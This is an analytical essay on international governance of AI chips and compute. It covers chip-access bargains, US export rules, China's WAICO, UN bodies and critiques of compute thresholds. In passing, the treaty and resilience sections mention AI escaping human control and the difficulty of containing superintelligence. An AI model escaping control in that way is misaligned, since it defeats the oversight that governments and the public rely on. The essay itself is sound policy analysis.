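In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar design from the standpoint of American foreign policy. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. Members would commit to regulating their own leading AI developers, sharing the benefits of AI, and keeping chips and dangerous models away from states that do not join.

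These commitments support each other. Benefit-sharing compensates a country for what it gives up by regulating. Members deny chips to countries that don't regulate, because those countries could otherwise take business from the ones that do. O'Keefe thinks the United States and its allies could make this work because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

O'Keefe says much more than Belfield about what poorer countries would receive. Members that profit most from AI would have to contribute, and the recipients would take the lead in deciding what they wanted. They might choose cheap access to models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. But if a country received chips or a copy of a model, it could leave the agreement and keep them. Cheap remote access avoids this problem because the supplier can end it, but that also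 leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier.

O'Keefe's central body would have less power than Belfield's might eventually acquire. It would write standards, but national governments would put them into law. Its experts would carry out inspections, members would review each other, and powerful members would use their own intelligence services and diplomacy. A state that persistently broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to chips. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator control their AI industries directly, which seems right given how little they have conceded so far.

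This arrangement works best when private companies build the leading models and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe concedes that a government might go easy on a company it sees as a national asset, or build advanced AI itself. The members with the strongest AI industries would have the most reason to do this, and since they also control the chips, other members would struggle to punish them.

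### How strong the lever is

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a set of governments that coordinate their exports of nuclear technology. Belfield points out that each item on its list with both civilian and military uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Nearly all of the companies at those steps are in the United States and allied countries. A handful of governments could therefore enforce a chip agreement, whereas nuclear controls need many more suppliers to cooperate.

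The comparison is a good guide to how easily sellers could block a sale, but it doesn't account for demand. As O'Keefe admits, AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Refusing to sell them costs the seller more business and harms the buyer's economy more, so both have a stronger motive to evade the rules. Because there are so few suppliers, one government could also break the agreement by leaving it. If the Netherlands resumed free sales of ASML's machines, no other supplier could take its place in the blockade.

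A ban on sales also works only while buyers need new chips. Belfield argues that a state cannot protect itself by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years or even months. This is convincing for a state that wants to compete with the leaders, but less so for one that wants a fixed capability, perhaps a dangerous one. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in two years a state could reach that capability with a ninth as many chips as it would need today. A ban would keep such a state away from the frontier but would not stop its progress.

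### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States briefly adopted a worldwide system of chip allocation in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, set out this system in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework extended controls on AI chips and added a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

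The Framework sorted countries into three tiers. It exempted 18 allies from the restrictions, capped exports to about 120 other countries and barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS would decide licence applications for the middle tier partly on whether the country had used up its quota, the law firm Perkins Coie explains.

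BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country's standard quota for the period to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, these chips would take about 23 days to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap would have kept a country from hosting the largest clusters, but not from carrying out a training run that Belfield considers worth regulating.

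Under the Framework, a country or company could get more chips by accepting conditions. Countries that gave the US government assurances would get a higher quota, though BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) listed none that had done so by February 2025. Companies could apply for their own allocations if they met requirements on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Chips sold under these allocations did not count towards the host country's quota. The broadest kind of authorisation was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, which would have helped the American firms that already owned most of the world's compute.

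The Framework was partly a response to companies choosing sites for cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, notes that the countries offering these may not share American priorities and may be open to Chinese influence. BIS also wanted to limit the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters, and to give industry three years of predictable rules.

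In May 2025, shortly before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The Commerce Department argued that the Framework would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Companies, partners and allies had all protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some of the anger was predictable, since India, Israel and Poland were all in the capped group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, recommended keeping the tiers but treating those three countries better, doing more to stop smuggling to China and using chips to win agreements with undecided states.

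The Framework is the closest any government has come to the bargain Belfield and O'Keefe describe, but one government set all the terms, and the conditions were mainly meant to keep chips and models from China. Unlike in their proposals, China could not earn access by regulating its developers. Since BIS never enforced the Framework, nobody knows whether countries would have accepted the conditions. The protests show that even friendly countries resent a ranking they had no part in drawing up. An authority in which countries shared decisions might face less resentment, though it would still have to tell some countries that they did not qualify.

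### American rules at the end of 2026

Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reported in June 2026 that BIS had still not issued a replacement for the Framework. A new rule formally cancelled the Framework on 19 November 2026. It does not restore worldwide quotas, and BIS now regulates chip exports mainly according to the risk that China will obtain or use them.

Direct sales to China became easier in January 2026. Until then, BIS normally refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a decision on each application. The change covers chips that were already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS still normally refuses licences for more powerful chips.

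The seller must show that exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. For each product, the seller's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.

These conditions protect American supply and restrict military use, but they don't require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. So China can now buy some of what the authority would offer without accepting the safeguards Belfield wants. The authority could still bargain with newer chips than these, but each licence on these terms makes its offer less valuable.

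The November rule tightens control over chips outside China. Chinese companies could previously rent American chips in foreign data centres. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send chips to any data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

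Morrison Foerster put the limit at 12 million TPP, counted across all linked data centres. This equals about 760 H100s, or one two-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule applies well below the scale of frontier training. Data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies.

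BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in these countries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls, but its summary of the rule mentions no safeguards that would take a country off the list.

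American policy has therefore kept the threat in Belfield's design but largely dropped the standing offer. The administration can still make deals with individual countries, but there are no published safety standards that a government can meet to be sure of getting chips.

### Will excluded countries make their own chips?

The main objection to this approach is that it may destroy the leverage it depends on. If a state cannot buy chips, or fears that it soon won't be able to, it will spend more on developing its own supply chain. Once it succeeds, it no longer needs the authority's offer and can sell chips to other states that dislike the safeguards.

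China is the only excluded country with a realistic chance of doing this. Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, but Epoch AI expects the gap in high-bandwidth memory to narrow sharply by 2028. At that rate, it would close around 2030 or 2031. That is a crude extrapolation from a forecast about one component, and China would also need better lithography machines and much more factory capacity. Still, Belfield estimates that an independent Chinese supply chain is "years if not decades away", and the forecast makes years seem more likely than decades.

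Belfield replies that American export controls already give China a strong reason to build its own chips. A Secure Chips Agreement would add little to this pressure and might reduce it, because a country that met the standards could legally import chips again. This is a good answer to people who want to keep the present controls, but not to those who would abolish them. It also depends on China believing that the offer would last.

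China has little reason to believe that now. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States announced worldwide quotas, abandoned them, relaxed its policy on sales to China and then restricted the foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. After seeing its access change this often, China would probably keep investing in domestic chips even while it bought American ones. A treaty would be harder to reverse than a rule from one government department, and O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members. But the treaty would have to survive changes of government in Washington, and the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to use chip access for other purposes, such as bargaining in trade deals.

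The deeper problem is timing, because Belfield's regime might need decades to mature, while the suppliers' advantage may last only several years. The authority would have to recruit its most important members early, when its inspections were still basic and it had little track record. O'Keefe accepts that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent supply chain and remained outside. In that case, the founders would have to bring China in as a fellow supplier with a say over the rules. They could expect better terms if they negotiated while China still needed their chips.

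## The case for an authority that spreads access

Belfield and O'Keefe would use chips as a reward for accepting safeguards. Other writers and governments see wider access as the main purpose of an authority. They argue that the most urgent harm from AI is exclusion, because a few countries build the technology and set its rules while the rest can only buy what those countries choose to sell. They want an international body that provides compute, models and training to countries without them and gives every state a vote.

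Political leaders usually demand a vote and compute together, although a country could get one without the other. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI and that each should be able to build its own digital infrastructure, according to Akorda, the presidential website.

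### What excluded countries lose

People in a country with no AI data centres can still use a chatbot that runs abroad. Supporters of sharing therefore have to explain what a country loses by relying on foreign suppliers. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, gives several answers:

- Models learn mostly from English, Chinese and a few other languages, so they work less well in thousands of others.
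- Universities without compute can't teach modern methods, and the best researchers move abroad.
- Some poorer countries earn money from call centres, transcription and junior software work, which AI is automating first.
- Foreign data centres can fail because of other countries' wars. Strikes on sites in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting.

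Sharing compute would help with the first two problems. It would do little for a call-centre worker, whose foreign customers can switch to AI whether or not the worker's own country has chips. Regional data centres might reduce the risk of outages, though an enemy could attack those too. Many countries also lack more basic things. About a third of humanity is offline, and hundreds of millions have no electricity.

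Stauffacher also makes the political argument that countries belonging to none of the major international initiatives on governing AI are unlikely to accept binding rules on extreme risks if the leading countries seem to be stopping others from catching up. In 2024 the UN counted 118 such countries, most of them in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

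Their refusal would matter little at first, because few of them could train a leading model. It would matter more as better methods reduced the compute needed to train one, or if companies moved their data centres to countries outside the agreement. So even a government that cares only about safety has some reason to offer access early.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

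China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Another eight, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all the signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not India or any of the five governments that control most of the chip supply chain.

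Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement article by article. Its main provisions are:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Aims | wider access to AI, fair conditions for developing it, and joint work on its risks |
| Scope | civilian AI only |
| Membership | open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| Organs | a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
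| Voting | consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Funding | members' annual contributions, outside contributions that the Council approves, and income from projects |
| Entry into force | after three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | at least one year's notice |

Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for large countries, so on paper China has the same vote as Lesotho. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present. If all 29 founders ratified, that would be 20 states, and 14 of them could carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than that.)

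The low number of ratifications is a bigger concern. With three members, two could meet and adopt decisions, and one vote would be enough if the other state abstained. The first few states to ratify could therefore settle the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most others joined. The agreement bases contributions on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's ability to pay.

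WAICO's functions are to match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, help members build skills, align their rules and technical standards, promote joint research and open-source software, and work with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions involves counting chips, inspecting data centres or approving training runs, so WAICO lacks the powers that Scher and colleagues or Belfield would give the authority.

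These functions also don't include supplying any set amount of compute. China itself has made the specific offers. President Xi Jinping said China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Xi also promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly formalises help that China was already giving individual countries.

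This is probably partly because China is short of chips and its own developers need the ones it has. It can share models and training at much lower cost.

### What the United Nations has built

The UN includes almost every state but has far fewer resources to share. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN expert advisory body, recommended a global fund for AI and a network of training centres. Governments and companies would give money or equipment to the fund, which would pay for shared compute, datasets, testing tools and models for countries that could not afford them. The advisory body did not recommend an agency with inspection powers, though it thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

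Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund in early 2026. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that would buy about 96,000 chips, with about a fifteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Nothing would be left for buildings, electricity or staff. The fund would transform research in many universities but would not produce a rival to the leading American or Chinese developers. Contributions would also be voluntary, so the fund could not promise any country a steady supply.

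In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two other bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras points out that neither can make binding law and that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Excluded countries can speak at the Dialogue, but it has no chips to distribute or rules for them to vote on.

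### A narrow treaty with access attached

Stauffacher would use these UN bodies to negotiate a binding agreement. Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning their own data centres, models and regulations, and some diplomats fear that this will make global rules impossible. Stauffacher replies that most AI policy doesn't need global rules, and sorts it into three layers:

| Layer | What it covers | How binding it is |
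|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | loss of control over the most advanced AI, and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm | a treaty |
| Technical cooperation | shared safety tests, incident reports and documentation for models | voluntary |
| National choice | content, data, uses of AI and industrial policy | each state decides |

Access is part of the treaty bargain rather than a separate layer. Countries without advanced AI would accept the treaty on extreme risks and receive help with compute and models in return. States would negotiate this bargain in the Global Dialogue, and the Scientific Panel would review which models the treaty covered.

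The treaty would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones. The lower figure matches Belfield's threshold. The proposal is much easier to accept because nearly every country could train models for its own use without coming under the treaty. However, it would do little to reassure anyone who thinks models trained with less compute may also be dangerous.

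Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and left most other banking rules to each country. Regulators choose these banks by size and by judgements about factors such as how closely they are tied to other banks.

This is a good precedent for keeping a treaty narrow, but it is less helpful on enforcement. A government has its own reasons to stop a large bank from failing, since its taxpayers may have to rescue it, but a government that is ahead in AI may expect to gain by breaking the limits. Stauffacher says little about how inspectors would detect violations.

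The nuclear precedent for sharing technology is discouraging. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many countries in the Global South think they received too little of that help. Stauffacher concludes that access to AI must come early and be funded, since governments are unlikely to trust a similar promise again.

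### Chips, computing hours or finished models

A sharing body could give countries chips, time on a data centre that several countries share, or the use of models that someone else has trained. These leave control in different hands:

| What the country receives | What it can do | Who keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chips | train and run its own models | the recipient, unless the chips need renewable licences |
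| Hours on a shared data centre | train or adapt models in its allotted time | the operator, the host state and the chip supplier |
| Remote use of a model | get answers and build services on them | the developer and its government |
| A copy of an open-weight model | run and adapt the model without permission | the recipient, if it has enough hardware |

Donated chips give the recipient the most freedom, but they are useless without electricity and engineers. Colossus 2 draws about 845 watts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, 1,000 donated chips would need almost a megawatt of uninterrupted power, and older chips would need more. The chips would also become outdated within a few years. Stauffacher therefore wants development banks to pay for power, internet connections, compute and training together.

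A shared data centre spreads these costs. Suppose WAICO's 37 signatories built one with 10,000 H100s and divided the time equally. Each would have the whole data centre for about ten days a year. At half the chips' peak speed, that is enough for about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. If the signatories divided the chips instead, each would have 270 and would need the whole year to do the same computing. Each would also need its own building, power supply and staff.

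The host state, the operator or a government with power over the supplier could still cut a member off. Under the American rule of November 2026, a WAICO centre that supplied much compute to Chinese companies would need the US government's permission to receive American chips, or would have to rely on scarce Chinese ones. Stauffacher's model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states govern jointly. Joint governance would limit the host's power but not the supplier's.

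Remote use of a model is the cheapest form of access to start, because the country needs no AI chips of its own, but it is also the easiest for a supplier to withdraw. CEIAS notes that in 2026 the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A hospital or tax office that depended on a model could lose it because of a decision its own government had no part in.

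An open-weight model avoids this problem because the country keeps its copy. Stauffacher expects countries to get most of the benefit by adapting such models to their own languages, laws, farming and health care, which costs far less than training a new one. Several Chinese companies publish their models' parameters. Two Swiss universities also publish the training data and methods for their model, Apertus, so others can learn to build one like it.

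The supply of new open models is less secure. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and another of the CEIAS experts, argues that Chinese developers struggle to make money from models that anyone can download and run. If they stopped publishing new ones, countries would keep their old copies but gradually fall behind. That is a good reason for development banks to fund open models, as Stauffacher recommends.

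For most countries, open models combined with computing time at a shared data centre look like the best choice. A country could adapt a model at the centre and take a copy home, which it would still have if it later lost access to the centre.

### Whether sharing spreads dangerous abilities

Scher and colleagues would object that every new group able to train advanced AI makes a catastrophe harder to prevent. Whether a particular gift of chips is dangerous depends partly on how much training compute one thinks it takes for the danger to begin. A gift of 1,000 H100s could reach the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban in under 12 days, but at the same speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower end of Stauffacher's range.

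But better methods would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. The same 1,000 chips could then train it in about six weeks. A donor that had judged its gift harmless could not take it back. The operator of a shared data centre could change the rules each year, check who was using it and refuse a suspicious job, so on safety grounds a shared centre is clearly better than donated chips.

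Open-weight models raise a different problem, because nobody can recall them or monitor their use. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. A body that helped countries use models already on the internet would add little to this danger, but it could add a lot if it paid for new and more capable open models. Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing, which the agreement's aims allow.

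Stauffacher's plan treats open models as public goods, but its treaty covers any model above the threshold, including open ones. Once the best open models reached that threshold, states would have to decide whether developers could still publish them. If states prohibited publication, the countries that had accepted the treaty in return for access would receive only older or weaker models, or remote use that a supplier could end.

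The objection therefore applies strongly to donating large clusters and publishing the most capable models, but only weakly to most of what poorer countries are asking for. Adapting an existing model to a local language takes a small amount of compute, and training officials or collecting medical data takes hardly any.

### What the sponsor gains

China proposed WAICO, will host its headquarters and has made the specific offers of help so far. Critics suspect that China will gain influence over the members in return. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, told CEIAS that such institutions shape what governments regard as normal by training officials, setting standards and building networks. Caster fears that WAICO will spread a model of state control over information. Blablová expects China to gain a group of states that support its positions at the UN, and thinks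 its standards will spread mainly through the Chinese models and equipment that members adopt.

WAICO's voting rules offer only partial protection. A Council majority could reject a Chinese proposal, but it could not make China fund a project or publish a model. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort WAICO's purposes, but the offers Xi announced came directly from China. No other signatory has an AI industry of comparable size, so members that fell out with China would have few alternatives within WAICO.

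WAICO's members have some freedom outside it. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO and has also joined Pax Silica, an American-backed initiative on technology supply chains, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*. A country that uses Chinese open-weight models can replace them with others, though switching becomes harder once its offices and software depend on them.

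American suppliers gain influence in the same way. One Emirati company agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips. A poor country that refused help from every supplier with political aims would probably get very little. It would be better off with several suppliers, models it can keep, and a shared data centre that no single donor can close.

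## The case against a central authority

Opponents of a central authority object for different reasons. The US government rejects international control over AI policy. Some researchers think compute is a poor measure of danger, and others expect limits on access to fail and would rather help society withstand attacks. Another group favours international cooperation on AI, but only on problems where it brings clear benefits.

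### The American objection

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his government would not accept "centralized control and global governance of AI" by any international organisation (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A US statement to a General Assembly committee that year called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". In February 2026 Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

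In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios argues that rules should be local because people in different places have different needs. He says officials can use safety as an excuse to centralise power, which makes it easier for someone to use AI for tyrannical control. He also argues that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compares AI to nuclear power, which he says the world left largely unused for decades out of fear.

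Kratsios wants countries to buy American chips, models and data centres and run them under their own laws. He calls complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country and promises that buyers will own what American companies build for them. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help poorer countries pay.

This offer gives a country less independence than the speech suggests. A country that builds on American hardware can write its own AI laws, but under the export rule of November 2026 it may need American permission for its next shipment. The administration opposes international control of AI, but it exercises a good deal of control over other countries' access to the hardware.

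Other governments see sovereignty as a reason for global rules. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a Security Council transcript, records Pakistan's defence minister warning that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because a few countries and companies hold so much power over everyone else. China wanted the UN to play the central role. At the UN's dialogue on AI that week, only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*.

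A better argument for national control doesn't depend on American interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that international coordination can mean fewer regulatory experiments, long negotiations and less freedom to adapt rules to local conditions. Experiments are valuable because nobody knows where the danger begins. If countries set different thresholds, they could learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a single global threshold might be far too strict without anyone finding out.

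This works well for harms that stay within one country and that the country can correct, but badly for an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control, because other countries would suffer from the failed experiment too. The same review warns that companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest.

### Whether compute is the right thing to regulate

Even a government willing to share power might doubt that the authority would be monitoring the right thing. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker particularly criticises the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, since revoked, and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, neither of which came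 with an explanation of why that number was chosen.

Hooker first argues that developers can improve a model without using more compute, for example by cleaning its training data. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they measure a model's size and not its training compute, and a developer can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on more data.

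Developers can also improve a model after training by having it reason step by step, generate many answers and keep the best, or look things up in a collection of documents. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques give gains of 5 to 20 times. If these gains are equivalent to extra training compute, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the old American threshold, could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶, well above it.

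Researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict the next piece of text, and they are often based on fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has risen fairly predictably with compute, but many other abilities have not. This makes it hard to justify any particular threshold as the point where a model becomes dangerous.

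Counting the FLOP can also be difficult. Some models consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which are used for any one question, and the rules Hooker examined did not specify whether to count the training of all of them. Developers also often build on each other's published models, so a regulator may struggle to calculate the total.

The American order also set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological data. One model used six times that much compute without posing any clear new danger. Yet a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

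Later work has mostly confirmed these weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the point about techniques used after training, and adds that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which may give it similar abilities while keeping it below the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds make matters worse by giving companies another reason to use less compute. This effect is probably small, since compute is expensive and most companies already try to save it.

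An outdated definition can undermine a treaty. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it didn't break the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979. If an authority took twelve years to correct a compute threshold, the technology it regulated would be very different by then.

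But the institute also defends simple rules that don't perfectly fit their purpose. A speed limit penalises some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

Supporters of compute thresholds make a similar case. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers will probably appear in those models first, so regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that compute is not enough by itself and recommends combining it with other measures, such as tests of what a model can do.

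The two sides have some common ground. Hooker would keep compute as one measure in a broader index of risk, and regulators would examine perhaps the top 5–10% of models on that index each year. This would suit an authority like Belfield's, which mainly needs to decide which models to test. It would not suit the MIRI draft, which needs to cap what anyone builds. A relative threshold can't do that, because some models will always be in the top 5%, however dangerous or harmless models in general become.

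Hooker's criticism therefore mainly weakens the idea that a model trained with less than some number of FLOP is safe. The case for a cap on training is less affected, because it needs only a looser link between compute and capability.

### Building defences instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) question whether governments should try to limit the spread of AI at all. The two computer scientists expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adapt. They class export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models as "nonproliferation", a category that would also include most plans for a global authority.

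Critics of a central authority argue that nonproliferation is very hard to enforce. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and the cost is small for a state or a rich company. Criminals can ignore a licensing requirement. As training becomes cheaper, regulators would have to monitor ever smaller data centres and impose harsher restrictions.

Limiting the spread of AI would also leave fewer companies in the market. If thousands of products relied on the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would be able to study the most advanced models closely enough to make them safer. And if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences.

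The alternative to a central authority is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) show how this worked in cybersecurity. Programs that automatically find software flaws have long been far faster than human experts, and anyone can download them. Governments did not ban these programs, and software companies used them to find and fix their own flaws, with better access to their own systems than attackers had.

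Governments could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help against any attacker, whether or not they used AI. The UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) also calls resilience the only way forward, though it combines this with international scientific work on AI safety.

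Some attacks may still outpace the defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids, and admit that governments have invested too little in protecting them. Scher and colleagues have a similar worry about biological weapons.

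This problem is worse if technology spreads as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe. Hospitals have to buy new tools, retrain staff and replace old systems, which can take years. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that attackers can start using a new model immediately. Organisations that adopt AI slowly would therefore also be slow to defend themselves.

Temporary limits on new models could give defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to this, and think testing models before release could help if governments did it well. But they point out that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so holding back a closed model would gain defenders only a few months.

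That estimate applies to a world where developers in several countries are racing. A worldwide cap would also hold back open-weight models, and could gain more time if states obeyed it. The short gap is therefore a better argument against restrictions by a few countries than against the MIRI draft, whose weakness is that it needs almost every country to agree.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Belfield's figures on the chip supply chain suggest that training does have one, because a few suppliers can keep a country from training the most advanced models. Kapoor and Narayanan are right about finished models that anyone can download and run on existing hardware, since chip suppliers can do little to control them.

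The main disagreement is about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that central control might help contain it, and that the competition and open models they recommend might make it harder to control. They call this tension inescapable. They give more weight to terrorism, cyberwarfare, threats to democracy and exploitative business practices, which they think concentrated power would make worse.

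The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, including that advanced AI would spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk are only personal judgements, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans research, but the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't mean the risk is low.

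### Choosing what to coordinate

States can cooperate on some areas of AI policy and not others. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine policy areas to see where states would gain most from acting together. The criteria are whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could move to avoid strict rules, whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate, and whether incompatible national rules would cause problems.

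| Benefit from international governance | Policy areas |
|---|---|
| Strong | oversight of compute providers; tracing the origin of content; model evaluations; incident monitoring; risk management protocols |
| Lower or mixed | distribution of chips; data privacy; tracing the origin of data; reducing bias |

The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the partner institutes, recommends leaving the second group to national governments or coordinating it less closely.

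The results support global rules for compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, more than for chips. A developer turned away in one country can often rent from a provider in another, and shared rules would close that gap. Providers can also see how much compute each customer uses, so they can help a regulator. The few countries that control the chip supply can restrict sales without a global body, and they would give up a valuable source of power by sharing the decision.

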